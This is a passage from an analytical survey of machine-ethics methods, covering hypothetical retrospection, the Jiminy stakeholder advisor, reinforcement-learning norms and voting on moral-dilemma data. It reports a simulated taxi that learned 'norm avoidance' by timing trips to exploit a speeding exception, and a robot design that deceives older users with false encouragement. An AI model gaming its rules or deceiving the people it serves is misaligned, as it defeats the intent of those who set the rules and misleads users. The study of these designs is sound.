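In an example from Hansson, you can take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. The holiday is worth far more than the apple, but you can't sensibly say how many apples it is worth. The program therefore puts the two in separate "utility classes", and any gain in the higher class outranks every gain in the lower one.

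| Action | Branch | Probability | Does another branch attack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | An apple | 1 | Yes, the holiday branch |
| Toss the coin | A holiday | 0.5 | No |
| Toss the coin | Nothing | 0.5 | No |

The holiday branch attacks the apple branch because a holiday is better and only the coin offered a chance of one. Someone who lost the toss might wish they had taken the apple, but this complaint fails because the coin had a 50% chance of something in the higher class and the apple had none. The coin therefore scores 1 and the apple 0.

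### A library on the night before a test

The main test case is a university's automated library. A student who has left revision until the last night is searching for something useful, and the system has loan records showing that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. It can use those records to recommend the book, or ignore them.

If the library recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so recommending gives an overall chance of

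0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54,

compared with 0.30 if the library ignores the records. Recommending also carries a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the library used their data.

The Manchester team ran the case with five sets of moral inputs. The expected utilities below follow from the probabilities.

| What counts morally | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice | Its acceptability |
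|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore | 1 |
| Discovery is in a higher class than passing | No single figure | No single figure | Ignore | 1 |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore | 0.3 |

In the third case, a student who fails without the book can complain that a recommendation might have led to a pass without anyone finding out. The program's explanation is that recommending had a slightly lower expected utility because of the risk of discovery. The team uses the procedure mainly because it allows this kind of exchange. People argue about past decisions in much the same way, so they should find the machine's reasons easy to follow.

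For the last case, the team offers British data protection law and the doctrine of double effect as sources for the rule against misusing data. The doctrine forbids achieving a good result by means of a bad one. The program receives the same input under either source, a state of the world marked as forbidden. Someone has already decided that looking at the loan records counts as misuse.

The library also shows how much of Hansson's concern about risk depends on the inputs. The student gets the benefit and the others bear the risk, but in the second and third cases the program only adds a value for passing to a value for discovery, and it would do the same sum if the student's own data were at stake.

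### What the procedure adds to a theory

The first three verdicts are the same as those from maximising expected utility. The two methods always choose the same action when utilitarianism is the only theory, there is one utility class, and one action has a higher expected utility than any other. No branch can attack that best action, because the attacker's action would need at least as much expected utility, so the best action scores 1. Every other action has a lower expected utility, so its worst branch must be worse than the best action's best branch, which attacks it and brings the action's score below 1.

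The two methods differ when expected utilities are tied. Suppose one action will certainly kill one person, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000. Both have the same expected utility. In the program, the branch in which the gamble kills nobody attacks the certain death, while the certain death attacks only the catastrophe. The gamble scores 0.999 and the certain death scores 0, so the program chooses the gamble. Hansson criticised risk analysts for leaving no room for extra caution about catastrophes, but in this case the program is even less cautious than expected utility.

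With only one rule, the same kind of reasoning leads the program to a familiar policy of choosing the action least likely to break that rule. This is at least more practical than forbidding every action with any chance of breaking it, which Hansson thinks would rule out far too much.

So with one theory and one class, the procedure mostly adds an explanation. Hansson considered a similar objection to his own version, that there is no reason to imagine the future if you only use the information and values you already have. He answered that hindsight makes people take possible outcomes more seriously, which can change their minds. That seems true of people, but a more vivid description of a branch doesn't change the weight a program gives it.

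When there are several theories, the procedure also combines their results. Utilitarianism produces numbers and a rule produces a yes or a no, which are hard to add together. The program converts both into the probability of ending up in a future where no attack succeeds. The procedure looks like a procedural norm by Herstein and Malcai's definition, since it concerns how to apply other norms and contains no view about libraries or data. Unlike Leben's imagined bargain, it runs each time the machine decides.

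### Unlikely futures and uncertain probabilities

An unlikely branch can make a strong attack. In the library's first case, there is a 0.6% chance that the student won't use the recommended book, will pass anyway, and the others will find out. That branch alone would make a branch with a 70% chance unacceptable, the one in which the library ignores the records and the student fails. The attacking branch's probability doesn't affect the score, but it does count towards the expected utility that decides whether the attack succeeds.

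An unlikely branch that comes under attack, however, lowers its action's score only slightly. If an action is indefensible in one future out of a thousand, its score drops by 0.001. Hansson's own fallback could reject the same action because of that one future, if it was bad enough.

Utility classes have the opposite effect. The program would still toss the coin if the chance of winning the holiday were one in a million, even if the alternative were a free apple every day for life. The team acknowledges this problem and says that expected utility clearly has a role. Keeling made a similar objection to Leben's crash rule.

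Probabilities are often guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones such as fair dice. The program accepts words as well as figures, using a scale by Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, on which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points. This lets users avoid claiming more precision than they have, but a small error may still change the verdict. In the library's third case, if the chance of discovery were 4% instead of 5%, recommending would have an expected utility of 0.34 and the program would recommend the book.

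Hansson thinks uncertainty about probabilities should make a moral difference. If a doctor knows that one drug cures 80% of patients like hers and another cures 70%, she should probably prescribe the first. If the figures are uncertain, she has more freedom to choose either. The program has no equivalent of this freedom.

### When the theories disagree

In the library's fifth case, utilitarianism favours recommending the book, but the rule about data forbids it. Recommending it breaks the rule in every branch, so that option scores 0. Ignoring the records scores 0.3, the probability that the student passes anyway. The program therefore ignores the records, although there is a valid complaint against doing so in 70% of the futures that follow.

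The size of the benefit makes no difference here. If the book would save the student's life rather than help with a test, with the same probabilities, the scores would still be 0 and 0.3. Utilities determine which branches attack which, but the score doesn't measure how serious a complaint is. Probability does matter. If recommending the book had only a 1% chance of breaking the rule, it would score 0.99 and win easily.

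How the program combines the theories can also decide the result. In the library case, the Manchester team counts the attacks from both theories, but the printed algorithm cancels two attacks when the theories target opposite branches of the same pair. The library ignores the records under either method. In the coin example, however, the two methods give different results if gambling is forbidden. When both attacks count, the holiday branch attacks the apple and the apple attacks both results of the toss, so each action scores 0 and the procedure permits either. When opposing attacks cancel, the apple scores 1 and the coin scores 0.5.

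The choice between these methods determines whether a rule against gambling takes priority over the hope of a holiday. The team calls its way of combining theories fairly simple and warns that incompatible theories could produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

### From single choices to plans

The 2023 program is a web application that draws the attacks as a graph and lets a user change the utilities and rules. It doesn't work out what might happen, so a person has to supply the branches.

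In the library example, recommending has eight branches and ignoring has two, which makes 16 pairs to compare for each theory. An action followed by ten uncertain yes-or-no events can have 1,024 branches, and comparing two such actions means checking more than a million pairs. Hansson's advice to look for the futures that are hardest to defend would reduce the work, but nobody has shown that a computer can find them efficiently.

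In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues extended the method from single choices to plans made of several actions. Their planner can treat moral theories as equals or rank them. If they are ranked, a lower theory matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open. They tested the planner on a laptop, using a simulated dilemma about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, and compared the verdicts under different rankings. The simulation had only 286 combinations of situation and time. They expect the amount of computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method only for small problems.

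Nobody appears to have run hypothetical retrospection on a robot. The 2023 work suggests that HERA, which Lindner and colleagues used in their robot IMMANUEL, could supply moral judgements for the method.

Both Manchester programs also depart from Hansson's idea that a person should judge the whole path to an outcome. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their planner assesses only the outcome of each path. If a care robot frightened a patient and then calmed her down, the planner could rate that plan as highly as one that never frightened her.

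## Settling stakeholders' disagreements by formal argument

Like the program for hypothetical retrospection, the Jiminy advisor works with arguments that attack one another, but its arguments come from different people and organisations. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe it as a component that recommends moral decisions to an autonomous system, using the views of the system's stakeholders, such as its maker, its users and the law. The advisor is named after Jiminy Cricket, who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. A first version of the paper appeared under the same title in 2018.

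The running example is a smart speaker that records the people around it and picks up signs of something that could kill many people. Reporting this to the authorities might prevent a disaster, but few people would buy a speaker that reported every offence they committed at home.

### From norms to arguments

Nobody can consult the manufacturer, the household and a lawyer each time the speaker hears something alarming. Jiminy therefore stores a set of norms for each stakeholder, which Liao and colleagues call an avatar. A norm has conditions and a conclusion, and applies when the facts meet the conditions. For example, because the speaker collects data, the user's norm "devices that collect user data should protect privacy" yields an obligation to protect privacy. The fact, the norm and the obligation form an argument.

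Four of the norms in the example produce an obligation directly from the facts:

| Argument | Whose norm | Fact | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The law's | The manufacturer made the speaker | Comply with the law |
| Privacy | The user's | The speaker collects data | Protect users' privacy |
| Report | The user's | The speaker has found a threat | Report the threat to the authorities |
| Record | The manufacturer's | The speaker has found a threat | Collect data without users' permission |

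Some norms don't create obligations. A constitutive norm classifies a situation, for instance by counting a company registered in Norway as doing business there. A permissive norm makes an exception to an obligation, for instance by letting a professional who must keep clients' secrets reveal that a client is dangerous. Permissions therefore override the obligations they conflict with. Facts override obligations too, because otherwise the program could infer that a company is registered in Norway just from its duty to register there.

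One argument attacks another if their conclusions are incompatible. All the stakeholders share one list of incompatible conclusions, and some conflicts run in only one direction. Law and Privacy attack each other, as do Privacy and Record. Record attacks Law and Privacy attacks Report, but not vice versa.

### Three arguments solved by hand

A set of arguments, with a record of which attacks which, is called an argumentation framework. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Jiminy, has an example about a self-driving taxi that can be cut down to three arguments:

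- **A:** The vehicle must not stop on the road.
- **B:** It is a taxi, and taxis may stop briefly to pick up passengers.
- **C:** There is a parking space nearby.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and therefore reject B. That removes the only attack on A, so we accept A, and the taxi has to use the parking space. If there were no parking space, we would accept B and reject A.

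This way of computing which arguments to accept comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. In the taxi example, C defends A this way. Liao and colleagues look for acceptable sets that are as large as possible.

There may be several such sets. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument is involved, one set contains the first argument and another contains the second. Liao and colleagues call the situation a moral dilemma when different sets contain incompatible obligations.

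### Three ways to resolve a dilemma

Jiminy first checks whether the situation meets the conditions of any norm. If it doesn't, the machine decides as it normally would. If all the stakeholders' norms lead to the same recommendation, such as sounding a hospital's fire alarm when a sensor detects smoke, Jiminy passes it on.

The smart speaker's stakeholders disagree. Taken alone, the law's norms lead to Law, and the manufacturer's norms lead to Record. The user's norms conflict with each other, but they lead to Privacy because Privacy attacks Report and Report can't attack back. Each of these three obligations is incompatible with the other two.

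Jiminy then puts all the existing arguments in one framework and adds the attacks between different stakeholders' arguments. This leaves two acceptable sets, one containing Record and Report and the other containing only Privacy. Law is in neither, because Record attacks it and the only argument that attacks Record is Privacy, which is incompatible with Law. Liao and colleagues list the conflicts between Law and the other arguments as solved at this stage, but they are solved only because neither set includes the obligation to comply with the law.

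If a dilemma remains, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms, which can add new arguments. The manufacturer's avatar contains the norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The law's avatar contains the norm that anyone doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Neither avatar alone could produce the argument that the speaker must comply with the GDPR, but the two norms together do. This new argument and Record attack each other, so the new argument can defend Law, which becomes acceptable again.

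There are now three acceptable sets instead of two, so combining the norms has made the dilemma worse. Liao and colleagues also describe a variation in which combining them helps. They replace the norm about the GDPR with a permission not to protect users' privacy, and find that the permission defeats both Privacy and Record, leaving only Law and Report. It is odd that the permission defeats Record, since it would seem to suit a manufacturer that wants to record people without asking. If it defeated only Privacy, the one acceptable set would contain Record and Report.

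As a last resort, Jiminy uses priority norms, which rank the stakeholders according to the situation. There are three in the example:

1. If the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
2. If it has found a threat, the law outranks the user.
3. If it hasn't found a threat, the user outranks the law.

The first two apply here, and they change which arguments attack which. Privacy and Record no longer attack Law, Record no longer attacks the GDPR argument, and Law now attacks Record. Nothing attacks Law or the GDPR argument any more, so Jiminy accepts both. They defeat Privacy and Record, and without Privacy nothing attacks Report.

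| Stage | Change to the framework | What the speaker could be told to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | None | Comply with the law; *or* protect privacy; *or* record without permission |
| Relate the arguments | Add attacks | Record without permission and report the threat; *or* protect privacy |
| Combine the norms | Add arguments | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; *or* record without permission and report the threat; *or* protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
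| Rank the stakeholders | Revise attacks | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

The final recommendation follows the GDPR but gives up on protecting privacy, which is strange because the GDPR exists largely to protect people's data. The program can't detect this problem because it represents "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" only as labels on a list of incompatible conclusions.

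Ranking the stakeholders may still leave several acceptable sets, or none. Jiminy could then leave the machine free to choose, or pass on the obligations from as many sets as possible without creating a dilemma. Liao and colleagues say they can't give a definitive answer on what it should do, and they warn that the advice depends heavily on how the acceptable sets are computed. A more cautious method would accept only the arguments that the framework forces us to accept, as in the taxi example. In the smart speaker's case, it would accept none of the four obligations once Jiminy had related the arguments, which would avoid a dilemma at that point but leave Jiminy with no advice to give.

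### Why not take a majority vote?

Liao and colleagues don't want a majority vote to decide whether an action is moral. They say a "yes" or "no" from each stakeholder isn't enough, though they don't argue the point at length. Alcaraz gives a better reason, which is that when stakeholders judge a situation separately and then vote, someone with a very relevant argument can't share it with the others and perhaps change their minds.

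In the smart speaker example, no stakeholder considered alone recommends reporting the threat, because the user's concern for privacy defeats the user's own argument for reporting it. A vote on the three stakeholders' conclusions would therefore not include reporting as an option. When Jiminy combines their arguments, it recommends reporting, because the law's argument defeats the user's privacy argument and so revives the argument for reporting. The vote would also omit complying with the GDPR, because that obligation follows only from combining two stakeholders' norms.

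A drawback of Jiminy is that it ignores how many people hold a norm. If a million users had the same norm about privacy, their arguments would have no more force than one user's. This protects a minority with a good argument, but it also means Jiminy can't give extra weight to an objection that almost everyone shares.

The avatars also can't change their minds the way people can. Habermas wanted the people affected by a norm to discuss it themselves, whereas Jiminy works out what follows from norms that stakeholders supplied in advance.

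### The framework as an explanation

Because Jiminy records which arguments attack which, it can trace why it accepted one and rejected another. If a user asks why the speaker reported the threat, the answer is that the only argument against reporting was about privacy, and Jiminy rejected it because of the argument for complying with the law. If the user asks why the argument for compliance won, the answer is that the speaker had found a threat, and in that case the law outranks the user.

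People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and the same record of arguments can be used to explain that. By contrast, Liao and colleagues think that a regulator may be able to use formal proofs about what a robot will do, like those of Dennis and colleagues for the consequence engine, but that most people can't. The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them, and the record is one way to provide it.

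However, the explanation stops at the priority norms. For many users, the most important question would be why the law should outrank the household when there is a threat, and the framework contains no argument for that.

### Who chooses the stakeholders, norms and priorities?

Jiminy is meant to avoid favouring any one stakeholder. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, note that someone who wrote all of a machine's rules might be tempted to favour their own interests. Involving several stakeholders reduces this danger but doesn't make the procedure neutral.

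Somebody first has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Liao and colleagues think that people who merely share an environment with a machine should have some say in how it behaves. But in their example, a guest whose voice the speaker records has no avatar, and neither do the people in danger. The whole household shares one avatar, although a parent and a teenager may disagree about being recorded.

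Each stakeholder is responsible for its own norms, which are public so that the others can criticise them. An engineer helps turn the stakeholders' views into norms, for example by asking them to fill in tables of situations and recommended decisions. The stakeholders share a single list of incompatible conclusions, and small details in it can change the outcome. Jiminy eliminated "Comply with the law" when it related the arguments because Record attacks Law but Law doesn't attack Record. If they had attacked each other, complying with the law and reporting the threat would have remained an option.

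The priority norms matter most. Liao and colleagues assume that these are given, and say only that their source depends on the field of application. If just the second norm were changed, so that the user ranked above the law when the speaker had found a threat, the same computation would have the speaker protect privacy and comply with the GDPR instead of reporting a danger to many lives to the authorities.

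Liao and colleagues add a condition meant to prevent stakeholders from raising their own priority. Suppose the police outrank the household in a life-threatening situation, and the two disagree about whether this situation is life-threatening. Without the condition, the police could win the disagreement by classifying the situation as life-threatening, because that would give them priority. The condition can't prevent whoever writes the priority norms from favouring somebody.

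"If there is a threat, the law outranks the user" is probably a procedural norm by Herstein and Malcai's definition, because it concerns which other norms take precedence and doesn't directly require the speaker to do anything. But with only three stakeholders whose norms are public, whoever writes a priority norm can easily predict its effects. Much of the moral content also comes from the stakeholders' own norms, many of which are ordinary principles that Winfield or the Andersons might have given a robot.

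People have to supply the stakeholders, norms and priorities in advance, so they could also settle the disagreements then and give the machine the answers. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply in the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* that a machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime. With Jiminy, engineers can add or remove an avatar without renegotiating everything, and can still see which stakeholder supported which decision. This seems a good reason to run the procedure while the machine is in use, at least for a device that will have several owners or move between countries.

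### From paper to a simulated taxi

The 2023 paper contains definitions, proofs and worked examples but reports no tests, and nobody appears to have used Jiminy on a robot. Jiminy may also be too slow, since Liao and colleagues expect the number of possible sets to grow exponentially from one stage to the next. They suggest that in a self-driving car, Jiminy should keep improving its recommendation until time runs out. For more sensitive decisions, they say the stakeholders might agree to stop at the first stage that resolves the dilemma, so that Jiminy ranks the stakeholders only when necessary.

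Alcaraz considers Jiminy unusable in its present form for machines that learn by trial and error, because it needs a lot of computing while the machine runs and has to approve actions before anyone knows their consequences. An action that breaks no norm now may make a worse violation unavoidable later. Storing the avatars in the machine also exposes the stakeholders' norms, so a manufacturer with trade secrets might disclose as little as possible.

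The thesis therefore moves the arguments into training. After each action a learning machine takes, the thesis's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses the avatars' arguments to determine from the result whether the machine violated a norm or had a valid exception. The machine learns to predict the reward and the number of violations each action will bring. It then chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and uses the reward only to break ties. Engineers can remove the avatars after training and reconnect them to investigate an accident.

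Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares, using avatars to represent a taxi company and the police. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 points for its task while avoiding violations.

In a second version, the taxi could wait without penalty until it picked up a passenger. The company's avatar exempted taxis that were running late from the speed limit if they were carrying a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast without violating the norm. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and later proposes ways to limit it. It is a familiar weakness of written rules, and having several stakeholders argue about the exceptions didn't remove it.

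The simplest form of π-NoCCHIO also weighs every violation equally, so stopping briefly on the road counts as much as speeding. Alcaraz suggests that designers could rank or weight the norms instead, though someone would again have to choose the ranking or weights.

The original group is now developing a version called Dialogue Jiminy. The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes a project, funded from 2025 to 2028, in which the avatars will try to persuade one another through formal dialogues. According to the project's work plan, the University of Luxembourg's *Organization*, the researchers intend to build demonstrators of both versions, use language models to turn stakeholders' ordinary statements into norms, and test the systems on self-driving cars and food recommendation programs.

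In these dialogues, each avatar will control how it uses its stakeholder's norms. This should ease the worry about trade secrets, but it may make the outcome depend on what an avatar conceals. In the smart speaker example, half of the GDPR argument against the manufacturer came from its own norm about doing business in Norway, which a more strategic avatar would probably not have mentioned.

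## Letting votes and surveys decide

Jiminy gives an argument the same force whether one person or a million people hold it, while voting counts people regardless of their arguments. The best-known attempt to let the public vote on a machine's moral decisions uses answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

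According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the website, has said that its original purpose was purely descriptive. But some of the same researchers realised that a car could use the answers to make decisions, and Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) worked out how in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing on any that an engineer could program, so society's opinion is the best available substitute. They would use it only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

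### Turning answers into a formula

In an example from the paper, a car is about to hit a wall, which would kill the three people inside, including a young girl. The car could instead swerve and kill a male athlete and the dog he is walking across the road against the lights. The program describes each option with 23 numbers, which cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

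The program uses a voter's answers to estimate how much weight that voter gives to each number. Suppose (these weights are invented) a voter's weights are −1 for each person killed, a further −0.5 for a child, −0.2 for a dog, and +0.3 if the victims are crossing illegally. Hitting the wall then scores −3.5 and swerving scores −0.9. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random variation and predicts that

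P(voter chooses *x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 2.6, as here, gives a 99.5% chance that this voter would have the car swerve. A difference of 0.5 would give 69%.

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated weights for 1,303,778 people from 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each. A car can't consult more than a million models in a split second, so they averaged them:

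average weights = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*.

In a dilemma, the car scores its options with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score. People voted at design time, so on the road the car only applies a fixed weighted sum. Winfield's robots beside the hole do much the same, except that the public supplied the car's weights.

To see how much the averaging distorted the outcome, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled from the separate voter models, held an election among them, and compared the winner with the car's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is a good result for averaging, but both choices are estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know what the real voters would have chosen together.

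The individual models may be less reliable. In a simulation with 20 voters and 20 features, learning from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time. The real data had more features and fewer than half as many comparisons per person. Later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's.

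A figure like 98.2% is also easy to mistake for a measure of how ethical a machine is. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no test can measure this. They prefer to talk about a machine's values, because people then have to ask whose values they are.

### One electorate, three winners

Suppose nine people vote on three things a car could do, A, B and C.

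| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so the car does A. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. B gets 11 points and A and C get 8 each, so the car does B. A run-off drops B, which has the fewest first choices, and the two people who ranked it first switch to C. C then beats A by five votes to four, so the car does C.

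The same preferences could lead the car to do any of the three things, depending on how the votes are counted. Someone who favours B can point out that B would beat A by 5–4 and C by 6–3 in head-to-head votes. Someone who favours A can reply that only two of the nine people thought B was best.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to remove this problem. It covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats all options alike (neutrality), and never makes a winning option lose because people moved it up in their rankings (monotonicity). If people's preferences follow the kind of model described above, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any such rule. The engineers therefore don't have to choose between these rules.

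Run-offs aren't monotonic, but plurality and Borda both have all three properties, and they still disagree about the nine voters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers voters whose rankings come from one shared set of scores plus random variation. If A had the higher shared score, any ranking with A above B would be at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Four people rank A, B, C and nobody ranks B, A, C, which suggests that A has the higher score. But two people rank B, C, A and nobody ranks A, C, B, which suggests the opposite. The voters are in separate camps, and no single set of scores describes them all.

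The guarantee applies to the Moral Machine system because averaging replaces a million voters with one model, which removes any separate camps. Noothigattu and colleagues say that keeping several models, one for each cluster of opinion, might be more accurate. The theorem would then no longer apply, and somebody would have to choose a voting rule.

They also prove that under the averaged model, the Borda count gives consistent answers when the list of options changes, which it doesn't do in general. Suppose half the voters rank five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Under Borda, *x* wins. If *u* and *v* are then ruled out, *y* wins, although nobody has changed their view of *x* or *y*. A car that chose this way might hit different people depending on whether its sensors had detected a gap it wouldn't have used anyway.

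### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the averaging step by itself. They imagined a public with only two groups, each with its own set of weights. For example, one group might want cars to protect passengers, and the other might want them to protect pedestrians.

Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow. The wider the angle between two arrows, the more often the two sets of weights rank a pair of options differently. Suppose a quarter of the public belongs to a minority whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's. The average arrow is then about 18° from the majority's, so the minority gets its way in 18/90, or about 20%, of the disputes between the groups. If the angle is 150°, the average is only 13° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins about 9% of disputes. The minority therefore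 wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the angle between the groups widens.

This calculation gives all the arrows the same length, but in the Moral Machine system their lengths differ. The model uses the same amount of random variation for everyone, so a person who answers consistently gets larger weights than a person with the same priorities who answers less consistently. Consistent people therefore have more influence on the average, although nobody decided that they should.

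All this assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its views so that the average is exactly what it wants. In some cases the two groups would keep adjusting their answers forever. Whenever they reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a research website had little reason to exaggerate, but they might if a government announced that their answers would control real cars.

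Other rules have their own drawbacks. If the program took the median of each weight instead of the average, the majority in this two-group model would always win, even when everyone was honest. Random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and uses that person's weights, gives nobody a reason to lie and gives the minority a chance of being picked in proportion to its size. But economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to luck and ignores everyone who isn't picked. Feffer and colleagues don't think a better formula alone will solve the problem, and suggest that people with conflicting values may also need to talk to one another.

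### Asking for reasons as well as votes

Asking people to explain their choices is one way to bring some discussion into a vote. Researchers at the University of British Columbia did this in an online Robot Ethics Survey with 826 participants. People answered "yes", "no" or "neutral" to each question, then either wrote a reason or voted for one that somebody else had written. The site divided them into groups of about 53 and listed the most popular reasons first, so that people could read the main arguments before deciding. The researchers were aiming for something like reflective equilibrium, which is also the goal of the Andersons' method, with each person choosing in light of everyone else's reasons.

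In one question, a driverless train was heading for five people but could turn onto a side track and kill one person instead. Only 37% said it should turn. In an earlier study of the same dilemma with a human at the switch, 90% approved of turning.

The participants' reasons help explain the difference. Many assumed that the train could stop, or thought it should have been able to, and gave this as their reason for answering "no" or "neutral". Others blamed the people on the track for being there. A program that counted only the votes might have found widespread opposition to sacrificing one person for five, when many of these people had rejected the question.

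In a smaller survey about a human bystander, participants also wished the dilemma did not exist, but nobody blamed the victims. Another question described a driverless car that had accidentally killed a child. In the two most popular reasons, participants again held humans responsible, including the child's parents.

The researchers treat these results as exploratory. They recruited whoever was available, and because participants saw earlier reasons, a small group could easily all back the same one. They also say that the survey doesn't morally justify blaming the victims, however popular that answer was. This seems right, but it shows that they were judging the answers by a standard that didn't come from the survey.

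### A robot that looks up survey answers

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State describe a robot that would act directly on survey answers. They designed it to help older adults practise sorting pills. Accuracy matters, but people with memory problems can find the training frustrating and give up, so the robot has to decide whether to offer false encouragement or an honest assessment.

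*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) describes surveys of 100 ordinary adults and 22 ethics experts on what a robot should do in scenarios involving pill sorting and a game with a child. The ordinary adults gave their own moral views, which the researchers call "folk morality", while the experts applied formal theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics.

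Chen and colleagues turned the pill-sorting answers into a library of cases. Each case belongs to one theory, or to folk morality, and to one of four situations, depending on whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly and is calm or frustrated. Somebody chooses the theory in advance. The robot then finds the case most similar to the current situation and uses a random draw, weighted by the survey results, to decide whether to deceive the person. In their example, the robot uses the utilitarian cases, and a calm user who is doing acceptably makes a mistake. The draw favours deception, so the robot makes a happy gesture.

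If the probabilities are the shares of respondents who favoured each action, this is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen respondent decides what happens after each mistake. It gives minority views their due weight, but someone could make the same mistake on Monday and Tuesday, in the same mood, and hear the truth on one day and a lie on the other. A lottery makes sense when two people have equal claims to a robot's time. Here people disagree about whether lying is wrong, and the person sorting pills could reasonably object to having a draw decide the matter.

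The survey questions described people dealing with other people, and the team used the answers to program a robot. Those answers may not apply to robots, since participants in the train survey seemed to judge a machine differently from a human. Chen and colleagues planned to test the design on physical robots with human participants, but their paper reports no results from such tests.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

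Each of these surveys relies on the assumption that a person's answers stay the same over time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs, changing the order.

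When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer between 10% and 18% of the time on average. Someone tossing a coin would do so about 40% of the time, so their answers were far from random but still unreliable. They changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult and took longer over it.

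Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found a similar range, 6% to 20%. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed. Some participants seemed to simplify their thinking over time by considering fewer of the patients' features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models predicted choices less accurately for people whose answers were unstable.

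Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow a person's earlier answer, their later one or neither when the person changes their mind. That depends on why the answer changed. There is a good case for counting the new answer if the person has thought harder about fairness to patients on the waiting list, but not if they were just tired when they gave it, though the two changes may look identical in the data.

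Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many voters. It probably would if the changes were random, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that they measured individuals rather than the group's verdict. But if many people stop considering the same feature as they get used to the task, the group's verdict will change too. The instability was also greatest in the cases that divided people most, where a small shift is most likely to change the winner.

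A forced choice can hide that someone has no settled view. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people with language models in similar cases and let the models express indecision, for example by tossing a coin. The models rarely did so, whereas people in comparable studies often hesitated. The Moral Machine required visitors to choose one of two outcomes, so it counted an undecided visitor's guess as a vote.

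### Where the moral choices go

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that voting can't replace moral reasoning, because whoever designs the vote still has to make the moral choices. They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages: evaluation, assessment and decision. Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War.

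In the evaluation stage, the program identifies what matters morally about each option and weighs it up.

| Option | It shows a naked child | It is in the public domain | It is a historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | + | Neutral | − |
| Allow | − | + | + |

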